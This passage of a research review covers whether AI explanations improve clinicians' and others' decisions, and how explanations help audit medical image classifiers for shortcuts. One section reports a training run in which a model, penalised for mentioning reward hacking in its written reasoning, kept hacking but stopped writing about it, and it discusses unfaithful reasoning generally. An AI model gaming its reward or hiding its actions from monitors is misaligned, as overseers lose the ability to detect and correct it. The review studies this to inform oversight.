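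The quality of the studies is also a problem. About two thirds had ten participants or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as low risk for bias. In three of these eight, the neurosurgeons did not benefit significantly from heatmaps, the breast cancer clinicians did worse with more detail, and 45 emergency doctors who had heatmaps of real patients' X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses. The other five mainly measured understanding, satisfaction or perceived usefulness. The review also omits both melanoma studies and the JAMA trial, which are larger than nearly all the studies it includes.

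Separating the two steps gives a clearer picture:

| Task and participants | Effect of the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, 10 clinicians | Error 7.8 days smaller | Error 1.4 days smaller |
| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | +5.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Melanoma (2024), 116 clinicians | +6.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Melanoma (2025), 76 dermatologists | Not tested | +2.8 points |
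| Insulin dose, 8 clinicians | Error 0.13 units smaller | Error 0.12 units smaller |
| Respiratory failure, standard model, 457 clinicians | +2.9 points | +1.5 points |
| Respiratory failure, biased model, same clinicians | −11.3 points | +2.3 points |

Only the second melanoma study reported a significant effect in the last column, but every figure in that column favors explanations, which would be a little surprising if they had no effect. Practice may account for some of the benefit in the first five rows, but not in the last two. Explanations of the kinds tested so far probably improve clinicians' accuracy by perhaps one to three percentage points on average, though some people do worse. The quality of the prediction matters far more, and these results don't support relying on explanations as a safeguard against a bad model.

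The evidence on trust is more favourable to explanations, mostly because it is easier to obtain. In the same review, 24 of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust or confidence. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies. One of these surveyed the opinions of 295 doctors in Taiwan, and in another 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Such answers are useful if the aim is to get doctors to try a system, but they can't show whether the trust is deserved. Clinicians can also overestimate their understanding, as 27 ophthalmologists often did when researchers tested them on six types of AI output.

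Clinicians do not seem to want to rely on explanations alone. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists from a Danish online clinic said in interviews that they liked seeing the factors for and against a prediction. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and they wanted ongoing data on how well it performed. Such data are scarce for explanations too. Only 4 of the 51 imaging studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and the review found almost no research on whether explanations made any difference to patients.

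## Why explanations can mislead users and what helps

Explanations made clinicians more confident without clearly helping them notice a model's mistakes. Experiments outside medicine suggest some reasons. Users may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. They may not check the explanation because checking takes effort. Or they may check it and find nothing that would help them detect a wrong answer.

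### People and AI with similar accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies with positive results had used AI systems much more accurate than their participants. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it will improve their results, whether or not it helps them spot its mistakes.

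Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the LSAT questions. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

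The participants were online workers, and the tasks needed no special knowledge, so the result might not hold for experts. It does fit a meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

If users treat extra information as a sign of competence, it should influence them even when it has no bearing on whether the advice is right. Mishra and colleagues created this situation in their experiment with used cars by choosing listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed or conflicted. Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more often, although it was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing a conflict did not change their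 decisions. The participants' response to agreement was understandable, since two sources that agree are usually more reliable than two that don't, and nobody had told them that this case was different.

Explanations can also raise users' confidence without improving their accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a heatmap or a written explanation, and they could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% with the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 with the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Some of that rise may have come from spending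 longer on the same puzzle.

### The effort of checking

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether comments to students were effective praise, which should name a specific achievement and connect it to the student's effort. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each comment when GPT-4 gave only a verdict and about 10 seconds when it also gave written reasons.

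Reading the reasons did not make participants better at catching GPT-4's mistakes. Tutors accepted 66% of its wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict alone and 75% when they also saw reasons. For the other participants, the figure rose from 75.5% to 79.7%. The reasons also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Highlighting words in the comment had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. The acceptance rates for wrong verdicts overstate how often GPT-4 changed people's minds, because people working without AI got about half of the kind of comments GPT-4 misjudged wrong too.

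Across all conditions, tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than the other participants did, but they also rejected more right ones and were less accurate overall. Scepticism helps experts only if they have knowledge that the model lacks, and without AI the tutors had been no better at the task than people with no training.

People took the time to look at the reasons and still followed more bad advice, so lack of effort can't fully explain these results. The best support for the effort theory comes from cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance but required more work from users.

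### Explanations that expose a mistake

The same review cites evidence that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim for themselves than on whether they have an explanation. On this view, a useful explanation points to something the user can check. Cohen and colleagues found a case where written reasons did help. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time, and divided them into four groups of 20:

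| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the AI's reasons followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. In a separate experiment, in which 100 people solved visual puzzles, no type of support improved accuracy more than the AI's answer alone did. People given written reasons corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

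A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage, while a fluent description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the shapes. The researchers did not test this. ChatGPT-5 may also have written better arguments than the experts, whose explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study and again helped only a little. The LSAT result needs repeating because each group had only 20 people.

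Experts also seem to benefit from explanations they can check. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two agents, with reasons and confidence scores. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent with 93% confidence reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon. Another, with 87% confidence, correctly answered nitrogen. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can find the mistake in the first agent's working.

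Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But different agents wrote different kinds of explanation, so those that cited clues may have been better in other ways. When deciding what to trust, the players also responded to quotations and surface similarity to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an agent was right.

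### Why written reasons need not match the computation

Language models now write many of the explanations that people see. They produce these explanations as they produce any other text, by predicting one token after another. Their training rewards text that resembles human writing, that people rate highly, or that leads to a correct answer, but it doesn't reward text for matching the internal activity behind the answer. Claude could therefore describe carrying the 1 when adding 36 and 59, even though its internal pathways had computed the sum differently.

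Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. Unlike reasons written afterwards, these steps can influence the answer, because the model processes them while working it out. But the answer may also depend on something the model never wrote down, and some of the written steps may have had no effect. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers but warns that it can be unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through intermediate text that meant nothing to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the original reasoning, which puts users one step further from the computation.

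Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

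The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about hacks more than to stop using them. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It shows that pressure to write acceptable reasons can make them less faithful, and a hospital that trained a model until doctors approved of its explanations might create the same pressure. However, the run was not part of any released model, and it doesn't show how often a model that explains a diagnosis leaves out something it used.

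### How readers respond to written reasons

Palod and colleagues tested how written reasons affect people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for each accurate judgement. Each row of the table represents 25 people.

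| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of "false trust". It was highest when people saw only the answer, although the researchers conclude that reasons and reasoning increased it. It is more accurate to say that one-sided reasons made people accept many more right answers and a few more wrong ones. Reasons for and against were the only addition that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. That 7-point drop could easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

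Participants said in 83% of cases that one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided reasons afterwards, so those reasons could not have described how R1 worked. Participants accepted 86.7% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the reasoning helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

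A written description can also make other explanations more convincing. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people heatmaps, SHAP charts and similar displays, with and without a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's sense that they understood the AI by 0.35 and their trust in it by 0.26. People who had seen few such charts before gained the most. Descriptions are useful if the chart is faithful, since many people misread SHAP charts. But GPT-5.6 Sol had only an image of the chart and some background information, so it could not check the chart against the network. A clear description of an unfaithful heatmap would probably raise trust as well, and the study did not measure whether people's trust was deserved.

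### A first judgement before the advice

One form of cognitive forcing asks users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist who has already described a scan can compare the advice with that description. But people may then defend a wrong first answer. In the trivia tournaments, teams missed a correct suggestion more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they gave up a correct answer because of the AI (1.7%). When one of the two agents repeated a team's mistake, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5%, and strong teams were especially prone to this. Every team gave a first answer, so we can't tell from the tournaments how the players would have done without one.

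In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence in the first answer reduced participants' odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Confidence was a poor reason to resist the AI here, because participants rated theirs at 3.66 out of 5 when only 37% of their answers were correct. Palod and colleagues also cite a comparison in which several remedies reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Asking experts for their own judgement first is therefore most useful when their unaided accuracy is high.

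### Uncertainty estimates

Confidence scores are a simpler alternative to explanations, and in Bansal and colleagues' study they worked as well. Scores are calibrated if, for example, predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough for a user to decide which advice to reject. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every case and is right in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong predictions.

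Gor and colleagues found something similar with their trivia agents. When the agents and the humans disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' confidence was barely better than chance. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that using the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. Nobody has tried this rule on a new group, but it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that people did not know how to use.

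### Arguments for and against

Evidence against the AI's answer gives users a reason to look for mistakes. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted either only the words in a beer review that supported the AI's verdict or the words for and against it. People who saw both relied less on wrong verdicts, perhaps because they were less likely to stop reading at a favourable opening and miss a negative ending. In the main study, showing both sides only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy, although there were signs that people were better at judging when to agree with the AI.

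Counterarguments also lead people to reject some right answers. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than people who saw one-sided reasons, but they were slightly more accurate overall (60.4% against 58.3%) because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people who saw both sides would be right in about 66% of cases, and people who saw one-sided reasons in about 71%. Counterarguments are therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

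The used-car experiment showed that displaying conflicting evidence may have no effect if users don't know how to interpret it. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict and stating how reliable the AI is when its sources disagree.

### Validation or explanation

None of these remedies works reliably, which strengthens the case for focusing on testing the model's performance instead. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus. London, the most prominent opponent of requiring explainability, argues that doctors already rely on treatments that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a rigorous trial is better evidence than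 a plausible account of why something should work. Preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to explain may lead to deaths. Similarly, Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to certify AI systems on their record of performance, whether or not anyone understands how they work internally.

Critics reply that a model's results at one hospital may not carry over to another, even in the same city. Drug trial results usually transfer better. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Critics also argue that doctors who prescribe lithium may not know how it works, but they know what they based the decision on. They can decide against the drug if a patient's age or ethnicity was very rare among trial participants. With an unexplained prediction, doctors may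 not know which of the patient's characteristics influenced it.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of patients. If a model is right for 60% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and for 92% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 90%. Blackman and Veerapen respond that doctors can compare a patient with the people in the training data, which requires developers to disclose how they built and tested the model but not to explain the individual prediction. They add that a model can give a sensible explanation and still be wrong about an unfamiliar patient.

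Measuring a model's average accuracy for each group of patients can reveal problems linked to recorded characteristics, such as age, but not to an unusual implant or a new type of scanner that nobody thought to list. A heatmap centred on the implant could help a radiologist notice the problem. But hospitals can't rely on this, because clinicians in the JAMA trial who saw heatmaps over the wrong part of the body mostly failed to recognise that the model was unreliable. Nor can hospitals assume that an accurate model will make doctors more accurate, because people respond differently to advice from AI than to their own judgement. A validation study therefore needs to measure both the model's predictions and the decisions doctors make with it, and to report each separately for the kinds of patients on whom the model is most likely to fail.

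## Using explanations to find a model's errors

The clinicians in the JAMA trial had to judge a model from six predictions. Someone auditing a model before a hospital uses it has a better chance of finding a fault, because they can look at thousands of explanations, edit the images and run the model again.

### A horse classifier that read a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a public collection of 9,963 photographs to compare a deep network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. LRP heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small, previously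 unnoticed tag naming their source.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Models like this are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was actually responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

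Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, so a person can review the groups instead of every heatmap. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

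SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### How to test a suspected shortcut

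An expert can follow much the same steps in any field:

1. Look at explanations for many predictions and note anything that recurs where a specialist would not look.
2. Name the suspected cue and decide whether the model should be using it.
3. Remove the cue from some inputs, add it to others, and measure how the predictions change.
4. Make random changes of the same size for comparison.
5. Test the model on data from another source, where the cue has no connection with the answer.

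The second step often takes knowledge of the subject. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes an intensive-care model in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. The visits are informative, but if the pattern of visits changed, the model could misjudge patients whose condition was no different. An intensive-care doctor is better placed than a programmer to decide whether the model should have this input.

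For the third step, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to a given class, add the cue, and measure the fraction that the model now assigns to that class. If adding a hospital's tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into the class "arthritis", the score is 0.9. They treat a model as relying on a cue if its score is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1.

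### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on two datasets:

| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from journal figures and websites |
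| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

In both datasets, all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could therefore get every answer right by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the disease. The researchers call this worst-case confounding.

The networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the collections used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to cause fewer problems because its images came from a single region. But they report that 58.1% of its positive images, and only 4.7% of its negative ones, were front-to-back views, which hospitals often use when a patient is too ill to stand.

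The researchers also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem. The journal figures might have shown more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays, but the drop remained when they counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

A drop in performance doesn't show which cues a network uses, so the researchers made heatmaps with expected gradients, using X-rays without COVID-19 as the baselines. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

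Radiological knowledge mattered most for regions that were less obviously irrelevant. Anyone can recognise that an arrow on an X-ray is not a sign of disease, but a programmer might accept a heatmap centred on the diaphragm because it is part of the body. DeGrave and Janizek, who were training as both doctors and computer scientists, pointed out that radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm or the heart's outline to assess COVID-19. They added that differences there probably reflected the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam.

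The researchers next trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. It learned from the two collections without using the classifiers, so its changes showed what a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably predicted the new class for the altered images, so at least some of the changes affected their predictions, though this test could not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

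Editing one cue at a time can show how much it affects a network's prediction. Researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% for the negative image. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network had plenty of other evidence there, whether valid or not. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the negative image's probability more than the marker swap did. In another negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images. The probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120.

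Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in both datasets, and the difference in shoulder position also appeared in both. If such a cue correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, it also raises the score at the other hospital. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure the share directly.

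Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many.

### Dermatologists name the cues

Heatmaps are less useful for skin lesions, where colour, texture and pattern overlap. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used generated counterfactuals to audit five melanoma classifiers, including two smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. For each photograph, they generated one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these images without knowing the classifiers' labels. They chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words, so the researchers did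 not need a list of possible cues.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. Some classifiers responded to irregular pigment networks or a bluish-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also named cues with little or no medical basis, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin, and an overall pink tint. For one classifier, the tint differed in 42% of pairs.

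The researchers could test the tint separately because a program can shift an image's colours without changing anything else, and they did this to 20,260 images. A pinker image made one classifier more likely to predict a benign lesion and one of the apps more likely to predict melanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. A clinic could therefore get different diagnoses by changing its lighting. Most of the other cues are less certain because no reliable technique could change a single feature such as the pigment network alone.

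The generator also mixed some causes together. Malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. It is unclear from the pictures whether that classifier responds to skin tone or to poor lighting, though either could harm patients with dark skin. The dermatologists could name only what they could see and describe, and the method gives little information about objects that rarely appear in the photographs.

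Agreement with the dermatologists was not a good guide to accuracy. One of the apps agreed with them most often about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the cases above, the researchers looked at images that contained the cue, and often had a reason to suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens without these advantages. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class as a cue.

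When an image contained the tag, attribution methods usually highlighted it, but they also did so for networks that did not use the tag. The table gives the average similarity between each method's heatmaps and a map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays: network uses tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
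| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the heatmaps barely helped to distinguish the two kinds of network. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to test whether the network relies on it.

Someone who doesn't suspect that a model relies on a tag may look only at images without one, where no heatmap can highlight it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms but can test only concepts the user supplies. Neither TCAV nor the attribution methods could reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

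In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations. When participants had not been warned about shortcuts, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median was 2 for TCAV and still 3 for the other two.

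*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some types may be able to detect these shortcuts. But even if a program can measure a difference between explanations, a radiologist might not notice it.

Some cues may be invisible to any expert. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could see no sign of it.

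### Predictions with the anatomy hidden

An auditor can look for shortcuts without specifying them in advance by hiding the medically relevant part of the image. If the model still makes good predictions, it must be using other information. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from the Valencian hospital. Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle over the lungs reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and type of view scored 0.72 and 0.60.

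They also showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with hidden lungs included 35 cases of disease, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. Surprisingly, networks trained on complete X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

These results don't prove that every cue was a shortcut, because effusion can extend beyond the edge of a mask, and a mask that follows the lungs' outline still shows their shape. Masking also can't show which cue the model used. When Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to look for it, some maps highlighted pacemakers, an understandable sign of heart trouble, while others highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason.

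A model can also pass a masking test and still have a fault. In photographs of the eye, networks could barely detect glaucoma when the optic disc was hidden, but reached an AUROC of 0.78 when only the disc was visible. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only the glaucoma images, the AUROC rose to 1. The networks were apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap centred on the disc would not have revealed this fault, because the disc is the right anatomy for detecting glaucoma.

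### Checking the data and automating the search

Explanations work best on cues that someone already suspects, so an audit should start with how the dataset was assembled. A radiologist can list differences between hospitals, such as markers, scanners and patient positions, before looking at any heatmaps. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports similar advice from the COVID-19 researchers, that each hospital should supply both positive and negative images and that clinicians should help identify possible confounders.

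Programs can check for some of these differences before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes may still contain shortcuts that no detective tests for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader approach that computes statistics for a whole dataset and selects images for people to review.

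Newer tools also try to suggest which cues a model might rely on. The system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes a cue, such as a classroom setting for a teddy-bear detector. It then generates pictures with and without the cue, compares the detector's scores, and revises its hypothesis for up to ten rounds. This automates much of the procedure above, but it requires an image generator that can draw the cue, which is easier for a classroom than for a scanner's noise.

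*S²COPE* (2026) searched 29,967 skin images for concepts without a predefined list. It produced descriptions such as "green circular patch", which matched coloured stickers that appear beside benign lesions. Of the images it flagged, 95.5% contained such objects, and it found 83.4% of all the images that did. When the researchers pasted stickers beside melanomas that the classifier had correctly recognised, it missed 74.9% of them. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, it still missed 59.9%, so it evidently still relied on the stickers.

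Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the data in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In chest X-rays, a drain can reveal that a patient has already been treated for a collapsed lung. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, had a language model judge which were spurious without any labels for drains, and penalised the network for relying on those features. In a test where the shortcut was deliberately strong, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images reached its ceiling. A language model can recognise a drain as a shortcut because the problem is well known, but recognising a cue peculiar to one hospital may still require someone who works there.

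## Turning attributions into hypotheses about the subject

An attribution that surprises a specialist may have exposed a shortcut, as in the audits above, or it may point to something real that specialists have missed. The explanation can look the same in both cases. Suppose a network predicts from a bacterium's genome whether an antibiotic will kill it, and an attribution highlights a gene that no microbiologist has linked to resistance. Before concluding that the gene causes resistance, the microbiologist has to establish three things:

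| Claim | How it can be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the gene | The attribution is unfaithful | Change the gene in the input and run the network again |
| The gene predicts resistance in the data | The network has learned a chance pattern, or could just as well have used another gene | Test the network on new genomes and retrain it |
| The gene causes resistance | Resistant strains carry the gene for some other reason | Delete the gene from live bacteria |

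*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (Sardar, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the last claim could be wrong. A network may pick up differences between laboratories, regions or sampling dates. If many samples come from a few outbreaks, it may learn to recognise the outbreak strains. Any gene those strains share could then look like a cause of resistance. The second claim can also be unreliable, even when accuracy is high, because the most important features can change from one trained version to the next, as in the antibacterial models mentioned earlier.

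An unfaithful attribution can still lead to a discovery, because the result of the experiment that tests an idea doesn't depend on where the idea came from. But experiments are expensive, so an explanation is useful here only if the ideas it suggests succeed more often than ideas the specialist could get more easily, for instance from the predictions alone.

### A knot's geometry and its signature

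Mathematics is the easiest field to follow this chain in, because researchers can compute the data exactly and settle the last step with a proof. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for an unknown relationship between two ways of describing knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians distinguish knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some are geometric, because the space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and other measurements. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that carries information about surfaces in four dimensions. Nobody had connected the signature with hyperbolic geometry.

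The researchers trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. Its prediction was exactly right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% by chance, and never off by more than 2. Signatures are always even, so 2 is the smallest possible error.

They then used gradient saliency to find which measurements mattered. They averaged the size of the error's gradient with respect to each measurement over all the knots, and repeated this for ten trained networks. Three numbers stood out, all describing the boundary of the region right next to the knot. This boundary is a torus, the surface of a ring, which one can cut open and flatten into a parallelogram. One side has length λ and runs along the knot. The other side, μ, runs around the knot and can lean, so it takes two numbers to describe. A second network that received only these three numbers was as accurate as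 the first. This is stronger evidence than the gradients, because it shows directly that the three numbers contain nearly all the information the first network used.

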